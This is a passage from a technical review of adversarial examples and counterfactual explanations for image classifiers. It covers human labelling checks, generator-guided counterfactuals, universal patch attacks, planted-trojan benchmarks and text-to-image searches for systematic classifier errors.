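Researchers should have people label images that the generator makes from random codes, without any search, before they judge an attack. If people reject many of these images, the generator or the labelling task is unreliable. DLFuzz's results on house numbers show why this check matters. DLFuzz, which makes slight pixel changes, kept the class of 99% of handwritten digits but only 50% of house numbers. House-number pictures are blurry and often include part of a neighbouring digit, so people might have disagreed with some of the original labels too. Even if people accept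 the images made from random codes, they may still reject those that a search finds.

Raters also need a "none of these" option. If an image is just a tangle of strokes, people who must choose among ten digits will guess the intended one about a tenth of the time, or half the time if there are only two classes. These correct guesses then look like evidence against the classifier.

Several people should label each image, and the study should report how often they agree. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two raters agreed on whether an image was recognisable for at least 93% of each tool's handwritten digits, but only 68% to 76% of its house numbers. The rule for combining votes also matters. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with an unusually strict rule. Attackers could submit any image, but it counted only if every judge called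 it obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle, rather than choosing "ambiguous / not obvious".

Suppose that 70% of people see a bird in an unclear picture. A majority of five judges would call it a bird about 84% of the time, but all five would do so only 17% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would also reject about one in ten pictures that 98% of people read correctly. All five raters agreed on only about half of Song and colleagues' generated digits, so at most about half would have passed this rule.

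Classifiers in the contest could abstain instead of guessing what a strange image showed. To stop them from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. A classifier lost if it made one confident mistake on an accepted image, and the first to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money. Brown and colleagues wanted defenders to beat three fixed attacks in a warm-up round before the contest. It is unclear whether the main contest took place. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) continued the idea of a contest, using ImageNet instead of birds and bicycles.

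Other classifiers that the attack didn't use provide another easy check. If most of them give the intended class, the error is probably specific to the attacked classifier, as with the generated digits that ordinary networks labelled the same way as Song and colleagues' raters did. If they all give the same class as the attacked classifier, people have to judge whether the image has changed class.

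### Human checks compared

The table lists the main checks with people. The percentages answer different questions, so they don't form a ranking of attacks.

| Study | Question | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Does the digit look handwritten? | 13 responses per question | Yes for 71% against LeNet, 88% against the random forest |
| Song and colleagues | Which class? | 5 per image | 84% to 91% kept the requested class |
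| Poursaeed and colleagues | Which class? | Majority vote | 99.2% kept the intended class |
| Riccio and Tonella (2020) | Which digit, and how sure are you? | 20, one per image | 69 of 90 read as intended for the better classifier, 82 of 90 for the weaker |
| Riccio and Tonella (2022) | Which class, or none? | 220, two per image | SINVAD kept the class of 58% of recognisable handwritten digits and 9% of house numbers |
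| Bartoldson and colleagues (pixel attack) | Which class, and how sure are you? | 3, plus GPT-4 | 727 of 2,629 images invalid |
| Fazlija and colleagues | Real or modified? | 346 | People noticed all six attacks |
| *Latent Transfer Attack* | Original or modified? | 8 | 19.0% of attacked images passed as originals, against 91.5% of untouched ones |
| Pal, Narayanan and colleagues | What does the X-ray show? | 1 clinician | Same reading for 95.9% with one disease, 73.8% with many |

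## Can a changed image explain a classifier's decision?

A search that changes an image just enough to alter a prediction can show what the classifier relies on, if the visible change is what altered the prediction. Zhao and colleagues hoped to use their examples this way. In one attack on LeNet, the search dimmed the vertical stroke of a handwritten 5, and the prediction became 3. To them, this suggested that LeNet seemed to use the stroke to tell a 5 from a 3, at least near that image. A person would probably use it too, so if the stroke is faint enough, "3" may be the right answer.

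But the dimmed stroke may not be the cause. The search changes all 64 numbers in the code at once, in a random direction, so some of the changes have nothing to do with the prediction. A rough calculation with the paper's settings, assuming the decision boundary is nearly flat around the 5, puts the selected code about 60 degrees away from the most direct route to the boundary. About three quarters of the squared latent change then does not bring the code closer to the boundary, though it can still alter the picture. Dimming only that stroke in the original 5 and classifying the result would test whether the stroke matters.

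### An explanation doesn't need an error

A changed image used as an explanation is called a counterfactual image, an idea that comes from statements about what would have happened if something had been different. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a bank's program that rejects a woman's loan application. A counterfactual explanation might be that the program would have accepted her if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer loan. If she instead gets the loan by claiming two pets she doesn't have, her application is an adversarial example.

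The same optimisation can produce both:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')+\lambda\,d'\big(f(x'),\,y_{\text{desired}}\big)$$

The first term keeps the new input close to the original, and the second is small when the classifier gives the desired answer. Neither involves the true class. Wachter and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning, therefore described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) also treats counterfactuals and adversarial examples as formally equivalent, and argues that they differ in what the inputs mean to people, who understand a change in salary but not a change in thousands of pixel values. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for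 the two are equivalent, and derives limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

Freiesleben replies that a perfect classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, because a search can change its prediction but never make it wrong. An adversarial example must therefore be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be.

A smaller difference, according to Freiesleben, is that a counterfactual should be the closest input with a different prediction, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough. Suppose the loan program ignores gender, but the explanation shows an accepted applicant who differs from the woman in both salary and gender. She might wrongly conclude that her gender mattered.

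An image can therefore fail as an attack and still work as an explanation. If a classifier follows the true boundary, its counterfactual images show how the classes differ in the world. But any other classifier with the same boundary would give the same images, so the images reveal little about this particular classifier except that it uses the right features. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) don't use a classifier. They take two sets of medical images, such as those of healthy people and those of patients, separate what the sets share from what is specific to each, and swap the specific part. They count it as an advantage that a classifier's biases have less effect on the result, but someone checking a classifier wants to see those biases.

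Counterfactual images reveal more when the classifier uses a shortcut, a feature that accompanies a class in the training data without being part of it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore examines whether the changed feature is causally connected to the classes. If it isn't, the classifier may have learned a shortcut. If an image changes only the shortcut, and the prediction changes while the true class remains clear, the image is both an explanation and a valid adversarial example.

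### Why pixel changes often look like noise

The simplest way to make a counterfactual image is to follow a classifier's gradient in pixel space towards another class. This tends to add recognisable features of that class if the classifier is adversarially trained, and usually adds speckle if it is accurate but non-robust.

A linear classifier for two digits shows why. It subtracts each pixel's overall average from its value, multiplies the difference by a weight, and adds up the results. A positive total means the first digit and a negative total means the second. Suppose that in a typical image of the first digit, 20 pixels on an important stroke are 0.5 above their averages, while 700 other pixels are only 0.02 above theirs. If every weight is 1, the total is 24, including 14 from the 700 faint pixels. But an attack that changes each pixel by 0.1 can reduce that total by 72. If the faint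 pixels instead have a weight of 0, the total is 10 and the attack can reduce it by only 2.

For weights $w_j$ that point the right way and typical differences $\mu_j$, the total left after the worst attack is

$$\sum_j |w_j|\,\big(|\mu_j|-\epsilon\big)$$

so a pixel helps only if its typical difference is larger than $\epsilon$. Adversarial training therefore favours the stroke, and the gradient of the resulting classifier shows the stroke. When the faint pixels have weight too, the gradient covers the whole image and looks like static. Deep networks are more complicated, but the same pressure probably acts on them.

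The faint pixels carry information. Freiesleben describes the view of Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples arise from features that predict the class well but aren't robust. The faint pixels may therefore be an accurate explanation that people can't read. A generative model can filter them out, but the resulting image may omit part of what the classifier uses.

Because robust classifiers are usually less accurate, most methods use a generative model to explain ordinary classifiers instead. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko et al., 2022) describes being limited to robust classifiers as a serious restriction, since robust ImageNet classifiers couldn't compete on accuracy.

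### StylEx: one attribute at a time

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, introduced StylEx, which trains a generator for the particular classifier it has to explain. The method has four steps:

1. An encoder turns a photograph into a code. A StyleGAN receives this code and the classifier's output for the photograph, and rebuilds the photograph.
2. Training penalises differences between the two images and between the classifier's outputs for them, so the generator has to keep the details that affect the classifier.
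3. A program changes one of the generator's style coordinates at a time, in both directions, and measures the average effect on the classifier's score over many images.
4. It keeps the coordinate with the largest effect, sets aside the images for which that change is enough, and repeats the process with the rest.

The program can explain a classifier's decision about one photograph by showing the most influential attributes separately or by combining them until the prediction changes. Lang and colleagues tested how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the predictions of classifiers that were at least 95% accurate.

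| Task | Generator trained with the classifier | Generator trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Swelling of the retina in diabetes | 100% | 0.0% |

The last row shows how a generator can hide what a classifier uses. When the generator was trained without the classifier, it produced only healthy retinas, so a search through its latent space would have found nothing that changed the prediction, even though the classifier was responding to visible signs of disease. The figure for cats and dogs is low because the animals differ in many ways, and changing 40 attributes did flip 94% of the predictions.

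People could also recognise the attributes. In a test where guessing would give 50%, participants matched animations of the same attribute correctly 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the task. When describing the attribute that most influenced the age classifier, everyone used the word "glasses". The classifier seems to rely on a shortcut here, since wearing glasses doesn't change a person's age.

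However, neither the flip rates nor the user study shows that the visible part of a change caused the flip. Training rewards the generator for images that produce a particular classifier output, and adding faint patterns can be an easy way to get that output. The generator might also add a few wrinkles along with the glasses. Photographing the same person with and without glasses would test both possibilities.

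### Guiding a diffusion model

Augustin and colleagues add noise to a photograph until it is halfway through the diffusion process, then remove the noise in 100 steps. At each step, the program estimates the clean image and calculates two gradients. One, $g_c$, raises the classifier's probability for the target class. The other, $g_d$, increases the distance from the original photograph, so the program subtracts it:

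$$g=0.1\,\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|}-0.15\,\frac{g_d}{\|g_d\|}$$

Dividing each gradient by its length lets the same settings work for different images and classifiers. A later method also estimates the clean image in a single step, and *FiRe* (2026) points out that errors in this estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable.

With an ordinary classifier, this procedure hardly changed the picture, just as AdvDiff's images barely differed from unattacked ones. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second, robust classifier and used its gradient. When that gradient pointed more than 30 degrees away from the gradient of the classifier they wanted to explain, they rotated it to bring the angle down to 30 degrees.

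The second, robust classifier makes the result harder to interpret. Gradients of different networks are probably close to perpendicular in so many dimensions. The combined direction is then 0.87 times the explained classifier's gradient plus 0.5 times the robust one's. But the explained classifier's gradient barely produces visible changes on its own, so much of what people see may come from the robust classifier. At angles of 15 degrees or less, the images often showed no features of the target class.

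Evidence also suggests that the classifier being explained affects the image. Counterfactual images for the robust network showed printed text when the target was the apple "Granny Smith". The text didn't appear in the images for two ordinary networks, even though the same robust network had helped to make them.

Twenty machine-learning researchers rated images from this method and two earlier ones. They found meaningful features of the target class in 62.0% of the new method's images, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for the earlier methods. They considered 34.7% of the new method's images realistic, compared with 24.6% and 52.2%. All of these images explained the robust network directly, so the study didn't test the combination of two classifiers. Participants also didn't have to work out which features the classifier used.

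The method did expose some likely shortcuts on ImageNet. Counterfactual images for "tench", a fish, contained human hands and faces, because many of the training photographs show an angler holding the fish. Flowers raised the classifier's confidence in "bee" even when the image contained no bee. The images for "tiger cat" acquired features of a tiger's face, which the classifier had learned from tigers mislabeled as "tiger cat" in the training set.

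### Filtering an attack

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use a diffusion model to filter a pixel attack. Their method, ACE, works as follows:

1. Add a little noise to the image and remove it with the diffusion model, using 5 of its 50 steps, then classify the result.
2. Use the classifier's gradient, calculated through the denoising, to change the image's pixels towards the target class. Repeat this 50 times, with a penalty for moving far from the original.
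3. Find the areas that changed most.
4. Denoise the image again, restoring the original photograph everywhere else.

Denoising removes faint speckle, so the attack has to make changes that survive it. The last two steps remove changes that the classifier doesn't need, such as those the filter sometimes made to a person's hair when the target was "smiling". The classifier gave the target prediction for 99.8% of the face images before these steps and 99.9% after them, so almost none of the predictions depended on the changes outside the selected areas.

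ACE was less reliable on ImageNet. For three pairs of similar classes, its success rate ranged from 47% to 97%, depending on the pair and the distance penalty. Jeanneret and colleagues note that the classifier uses the surroundings as well as the object, so changing only the animal may not be enough to change the decision.

They also tested two explanations by photographing people. Many of their counterfactual images suggested that frowning could make a classifier label a young person "old". They photographed someone with and without a frown in the same setting, and the prediction changed as expected. Other images suggested that the classifier used high cheekbones and red cheeks to recognise a smile. The classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up increased its confidence.

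The cheekbone photograph is a valid adversarial example made without a generator, so generator artefacts can't explain the result. Jeanneret and colleagues tried the test on very few people, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

### Did the classifier or the generator choose the change?

When a search needs to change one feature, the generator may also change others that often accompany it, as with the eyeglasses control in Joshi and colleagues' face editor. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier's boundary, what the generator learned about realistic images, or an accident of the search.

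Several methods limit where an image can change. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) allows changes only in a region chosen in advance, while *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to choose the region during denoising. Restricting the region keeps the background intact, but it can't separate features in the same place. A generator that draws a smile may also raise the cheekbones, and a mask around the face would allow both changes.

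Another approach is to let users switch named concepts on and off, as Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) do in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. They report prediction-flip rates on CelebA that match or exceed those of earlier methods. Their edits also respect correlations between features, which helps keep the images realistic but can make it harder to tell which of two correlated features the classifier uses.

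The generator can also add its own information about the classes. If it receives a label or a prompt, it may draw features that the classifier doesn't use. To avoid this, Augustin and colleagues chose a diffusion model that isn't conditioned on class, but their robust classifier still adds class information. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises a similar concern about encoders that don't match the classifier, and cites earlier work that prioritizes faithfulness over plausible images.

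*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes a method that uses no generator. It finds the parts of images that already cause the classifier to predict a disease and transfers them to another image. This avoids the biases a generator would introduce but can produce an unnatural composite. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that if an image contains unusual artefacts, it is unclear whether the inserted object or the artefacts changed the prediction.

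*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a perfect generator wouldn't be enough to explain a classifier's decision. A search for the smallest change can easily end in a small irregularity on the data manifold, such as a small region of errors, that doesn't represent the classifier's general behaviour. For example, if a classifier usually recognises a smile by the mouth but errs at one particular tilt of the head, the changed image may differ only in the tilt.

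Bender and colleagues train a smoother copy of the classifier and use its gradients to guide the search for a counterfactual. The search stops only when the original classifier changes its answer. They then block the same change to the image and search again. If a classifier uses a hat, a bow tie and the background, for example, the search might remove the bow tie in one image and the hat in the next. This shows several of the features the classifier uses, but smoothing could hide an important fault that affects only a few inputs.

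*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) checks whether images that flip one classifier's prediction also flip a retrained model's. If most do, the changes probably don't depend on accidents of one network's weights. A shortcut in the training data should still pass this test, because both models can learn it. The test should also filter out mistakes specific to one network, even if those are what an auditor of that network needs to know about.

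### Tests with known answers

When researchers plant a shortcut, they know what to look for. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports such a test with classifiers that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The researchers created ten levels of correlation between effusion and the view from which the X-ray was taken. They then used a generator to change only the view and counted how often the classifier's answer changed.

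The classifier's answer changed in 11% of cases without a planted correlation and in 47% with the strongest one. Yet on real images, the chance that a classifier scored a diseased patient above a healthy one stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten models. If the test set has the same bias as the training set, changing a single feature can reveal a shortcut that doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy.

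A view change shouldn't affect the diagnosis, so the 11% could come from unstable predictions or from unintended changes by the generator. The increase from 11% to 47% is therefore better evidence of the shortcut than the 47% alone. Adding counterfactual images to the training data kept the rate at 11.5% even under the strongest bias. However, if the same generator made the training and test images, the classifier may have partly learned to ignore that generator's edits.

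Researchers can also use single-feature edits to look for unplanned shortcuts. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) generated faces using a model of how features affect one another, so they could change some features and not others. They found that a standard CelebA classifier was biased by skin and hair colour, and that a penalty based on the counterfactual images could remove these biases. People couldn't tell the edited faces from ones the generator had rebuilt without edits, so obvious artefacts are unlikely to have caused the measured bias.

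An explanation also has to help the people who use it. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested this with 240 participants. They used artificial images, controlled which attributes mattered to the classifier, and asked participants to identify those attributes. Some participants saw counterfactual images, some saw concept-based explanations, and others saw only various images with the classifier's predictions.

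Overall, the counterfactual images worked about as well as the images with predictions, though they helped participants identify some attributes more accurately. The concept-based explanations did worse. The study used an invertible neural network, so newer diffusion methods might do better, but realistic images and high flip rates aren't enough to show that they would.

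## Can latent-space search reveal a classifier's general weaknesses?

A latent-space search can reveal a general weakness if it leads to a description that predicts errors on new photographs. A classifier labelling one fly a bee is a fact about a single image, but anyone can use other pictures to test the claim that it tends to label flies as bees when they sit on flowers. Some such claims have held up, but many haven't. In one test on real photographs, 6 of 36 descriptions led to more errors, and the other 30 led to none.

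### One patch for many photographs

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, search for a single change that works on many photographs. They use BigGAN to draw a small square picture, or patch, and paste it into ImageNet photographs at random positions, where it covers a sixteenth of the image. The search adjusts the numbers in one of BigGAN's inner layers until a ResNet-50 gives the patched photographs a chosen wrong label:

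$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to BigGAN's inner layer, and $A$ is the photograph $x$ with the patch at position $l$, after a transformation $t$ such as a blur or a rotation. The loss averages over photographs, positions and transformations, so the patch can't depend on the details of one photograph. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ penalises fine-grained patterns, and in some versions it also rewards patches that look realistic and don't resemble the target class. Another version of the attack changes one region of a generated image instead of adding a patch.

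A person then looks at several patches and tries to describe what they have in common. The patches that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured balls, which suggested a traffic light. When Casper and colleagues pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". BigGAN didn't generate the traffic light, so a hidden pattern in its output can't explain the result. The new label is also clearly wrong, because the image still shows a bee.

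The test matters because the patches work suspiciously well. When Casper and colleagues pasted in small pictures of the target class itself, the network gave that class an average probability of only 0.24%. An effective patch must therefore do more than add a small picture of a fly, and some of its effect may come from details people don't notice.

These pasting tests show that a description can work, but not how often it does. For most attacks, Casper and colleagues considered up to ten natural pictures to paste. They pasted the object into 50 photographs of the source class, then displayed the six where confidence in the target class rose most and reported the average confidences for those six. An object that worked on only 12% of the photographs could therefore produce equally impressive results.

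A test with printed patches gives a better idea of the success rate. Casper and colleagues generated 100 patches, printed the ten most effective and photographed each beside nine objects that the network normally recognised. Over the 90 photographs, the average probability of the target class was 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so the patches worked well in some photographs and barely at all in others. These results are for the ten best patches, but the photographs were not used to select them.

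The attack was less reliable against a network whose gradients the search didn't use. Many patches made against a group of seven other networks failed on the ResNet-50, though a sizeable fraction gave the target class an average probability above 10%. Casper and colleagues also found that some patches did resemble the target class. One looked like a crane but had the colours of a pufferfish, its target class, and those colours may stand out more when the patch is small.

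### Automating the pasting test

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li et al., 2023) introduced SNAFUE, which chooses the natural pictures automatically. For each attack, the program makes ten patches with a generator and compares the network's internal response to them with its response to 265,457 natural pictures. It excludes pictures for which the network ranks the target class among its ten most likely answers, then selects the 300 most similar from the rest. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten pictures that work best.

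They tried this on a ResNet-18, using each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the source and the five classes that the network most often confused with it as targets. Of the 50,000 pictures that the program kept, 6.9% caused the chosen error in at least half of the photographs, compared with 10.4% of similarly screened pieces cut from photographs of the target class. Some of the errors suggest gaps in the training data. For example, young children made the network classify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. Others suggest that the network confuses similar visual patterns, such as those of black-and-white birds and killer whales.

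Even 6.9% may be too high for new photographs. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so the program probably used the same photographs to select the pictures and to score them. Suppose 20 of the 300 candidates have a true success rate of 40%. By chance, about two of them will reach 50% on any given set of 50 photographs, and the program will tend to keep those two. Scoring the selected pictures on a second set of photographs would remove this bias.

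The results were much weaker for unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to make the network label clothing as traffic-related objects, because a car's vision system might miss a pedestrian this way. Only one of 1,000 natural pictures worked on at least half of the photographs, although the generated patches usually did. For 87 of the 100 pairs of classes, at least one picture worked on at least one photograph, but each pair was tested with ten pictures on 50 photographs, so it needed only one success in 500 attempts to be counted.

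### Can people find a fault that researchers planted?

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's weaknesses, so it is hard to know what a search has missed. Casper and colleagues therefore planted 12 faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50 and tested whether various tools helped people to find them. They planted the faults by training the network further on ImageNet with a few altered examples. For one fault, they pasted a smiley emoji into one in 3,000 images and changed the label to "bullfrog". The training lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

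| Kind of fault | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (4) | A smiley emoji turns any prediction into "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style (4) | The texture of wood grain turns "ladle" into "capuchin", a monkey | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object (4) | A fork in the scene turns any prediction into "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

They tested nine feature-synthesis methods, which create pictures meant to trigger the fault. These included the latent-space patch attack, a version of it that retrains the generator, and SNAFUE. Each method made 100 pictures per fault. The ten with the best loss were shown to 100 people, who tried to identify the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

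The best method scored 49%, which means that people recognised the trigger about 42% of the time if they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise it. The two latent-space attacks and SNAFUE were among the four best methods. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods together worked slightly better than any single method. No method was generally successful for the style faults. CLIP, tested the same way as a possible automatic judge, did worse than people.

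Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the prediction. The test images already contained a patch trigger, so the task was just to locate it. Only one method, which covers parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector.

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools achieve more than attribution tools with less to work with. They are right that attribution can't find a trigger that is missing from the available images. However, their experiments don't compare the two directly. People judged the synthesis methods, while a program scored the attribution methods by how well the highlighted pixels matched the patch. A person might still identify an emoji from a blurry highlight that scores badly.

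*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition on the same network, in which a retrained BigGAN generator beat the 49% record. Competitors also had to identify four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, and SNAFUE identified only the spoon. Across the benchmark and the competition, at least one method helped people find each patch and natural-object trigger, but the style faults remained hard to find.

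Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the faulty network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, ranks words by how much more sensitive the faulty network is to them than the clean one is. Someone checking an ordinary classifier usually has no clean copy, so these results may not carry over.

The test is easier than a real audit in other ways too. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planted triggers tend to have an unusually strong effect, and that people may pick the right option because a useless picture resembles it by chance. The test also specified which wrong class each method should target. An auditor looking for every possible confusion between ImageNet's classes would have to consider 999,000 pairs, and would not have a list of eight possible triggers for each.

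But a low score doesn't prove that a tool is useless, since the tool might find a real weakness that the score doesn't count because nobody planted it.

### Searching for descriptions

A text-to-image model makes it possible to search for descriptions instead of latent codes. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, look for a description $z$ that makes errors more common for images of class $y$:

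$$P\big(f(x)\neq y\mid z,y\big) > P\big(f(x)\neq y\mid y\big)$$

Their program works as follows:

1. Generate many images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and keep the ones that the classifier gets wrong.
2. Group similar errors and use a captioning model to describe each group.
3. Generate new images from each description and measure the error rate.
4. Simplify the best description and check that the error rate stays high.

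The third step largely solves the selection problem in the pasting tests, because it measures the error rate on different images from those the description was based on. For the main examples, Wiles and colleagues picked three classes at random, chose a wrong label for each by hand, and generated images until a ResNet-50 made the chosen error 20 times.

| True class and wrong label | Added description | Error rate without it | Error rate with it |
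|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, "snow leopard" | The background is green | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly, "bee" | It is on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, "chainlink fence" | It is in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

The increases are large, at 14, 497 and 3,721 times, but mostly because the starting rates are tiny. Fewer than 1% of the images of flies on flowers got the label "bee". There was also a better description of the cats. When Wiles and colleagues tried Persian cats in the snow, the network chose "snow leopard" five times as often as it did with a green background.

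Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, search more evenly. An expert lists the features that might vary, such as colour, viewpoint and background, and their method, PromptAttack, builds prompts from combinations of them. Six features with five options each give 15,625 combinations, but 25 well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of options from different features. PromptAttack can find errors that occur only when several unusual features appear together. For minivans, it found that a VGG16 often labelled one group as snowplows, a large vision transformer labelled another as pickups, and a ResNet-50 labelled a third as police vans.

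Metzen and colleagues rank the groups by the classifier's median score for the true class, so that a few badly generated images don't dominate the result. But a median can also hide a real weakness. If a classifier confidently misclassifies 40% of a group and confidently gets the rest right, the median score is still high.

### Do the descriptions work on real photographs?

Wiles and colleagues tested their descriptions on pictures from Google Image Search, using 30 photographs for each query. Specifying a flower in the search raised the number of flies labelled as bees from none to two, and specifying a net raised the number of crayfish labelled as fences from none to four. With so few photographs, either increase could easily be chance (p-values of about 0.49 and 0.11 on a standard test).

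They tested 36 more descriptions, using the first 100 photographs for each query and five ResNet-50s. All six descriptions that led to errors on real photographs made those errors more common. The clearest increase was for robins, which the networks labelled as hummingbirds 1.1% of the time in general and 10.3% of the time when the robins were in flight. This is good evidence of a general weakness, because the photographs were new and didn't come from a generator.

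The other 30 descriptions produced none of the predicted errors. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs. This could explain the rarer errors, since an error with a true rate of 1% has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 photographs. But it can't explain why the original network labelled 75% of the generated envelopes with a red dot as ping-pong balls, while the networks made this error on none of the real photographs. Perhaps the photographs didn't match the description, the generator drew strange envelopes, or the weakness was specific to the original network.

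Error rates on generated images can also be too low. The ResNet-50 failed on only 0.48% of generated flies but on 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set, probably because the generator produces flies in typical poses and settings. The generator also over-represents some unusual cases. About 9% of its crayfish images contained a blue one, although only about one crayfish in 10,000 turns blue. A description can therefore identify a real weakness even when the measured error rate is wrong.

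The generator is probably least reliable for the rare cases that auditors most want to test. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched for prompts that text-to-image models draw incorrectly and found over 247,000 groups of errors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. It links these errors to a shortage of training images. If a scene is rare on the web, both the classifier and the generator may have failed to learn it.

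Captions can introduce another bias. *Symbal* (2026) looks for systematic errors in captions written by models. If a captioning model often mentions flowers that aren't there, "on a flower" could end up describing an unrelated weakness. Generating new images from the description would usually expose this mistake, because the classifier's error rate wouldn't rise on them.

Several recent methods avoid some of these problems by starting from real images. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to suggest possible weaknesses, combines these suggestions with descriptions of image regions, and tests them statistically. It also introduces a benchmark of weaknesses that experts identified in several object detectors and a segmentation model. These weaknesses arose naturally, unlike the planted faults, but the experts may have missed some.

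*CB-SLICE* (2026) argues that external language and vision models may produce plausible explanations of a classifier's failures that have little to do with how the classifier works. Its method instead searches the internal concepts of classifiers that first predict named concepts and then use them to choose a class. This ties the explanation more closely to the classifier's decision, but the method only works on classifiers built this way.

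### What changes as classifiers improve?

Wiles and colleagues tested the description "on a flower" on two vision transformers that are considerably more accurate on ImageNet than the ResNet-50. The last column below is calculated from the error rates.

| Classifier | Flies labelled "bee" | Flies on flowers labelled "bee" | Images needed for 20 errors on flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 2,800 |
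| ViT-B/32 | 0.0002% | 0.0228% | About 88,000 |
| ViT-B/8 | 0.0002% | 0.0027% | About 740,000 |

All three classifiers have the same weakness, but measuring it by this search takes over 250 times as many images for ViT-B/8 as for the ResNet-50. The comparison probably makes the transformers look better than they are, because Wiles and colleagues chose this example after finding it in the ResNet-50. Each transformer might do worse on a different description.

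Separate searches found 12,332 images that fooled a 76%-accurate ResNet-50 and 9,536 that fooled an 80%-accurate transformer. Only a limited number of images were kept per description, so these counts aren't error rates, but the search still found plenty of failures in the more accurate network. Networks first trained on a much larger version of ImageNet also misclassified 39% to 53% of the images that had fooled the ResNet-50, and 50% to 61% of those that had fooled the transformer. As with the transferred diffusion attacks, some of these errors may come from the generator rather than the classifiers.

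Models with even broader training still have weaknesses. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a program to ask a vision-language model questions about the images in a dataset and to adapt the questions to the model's mistakes. The program searches for difficult questions instead of searching a generator's latent space, and the paper gives no reason to expect a latent-space patch to work as well on such a model as on a ResNet-50.

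More computing power can help find rarer classifier errors, but it doesn't remove the generator's mistakes. Wiles and colleagues estimate that their generator draws the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts. Even if it drew a bee in only 1 of every 10,000 images meant to show a fly on a flower, ViT-B/8 would correctly label nearly four of these bees for every fly it mislabelled. People would then have to check about 100 images to confirm 20 errors. That is still a small job, because the program can discard the hundreds of thousands of images for which the classifier's label matches the prompt.
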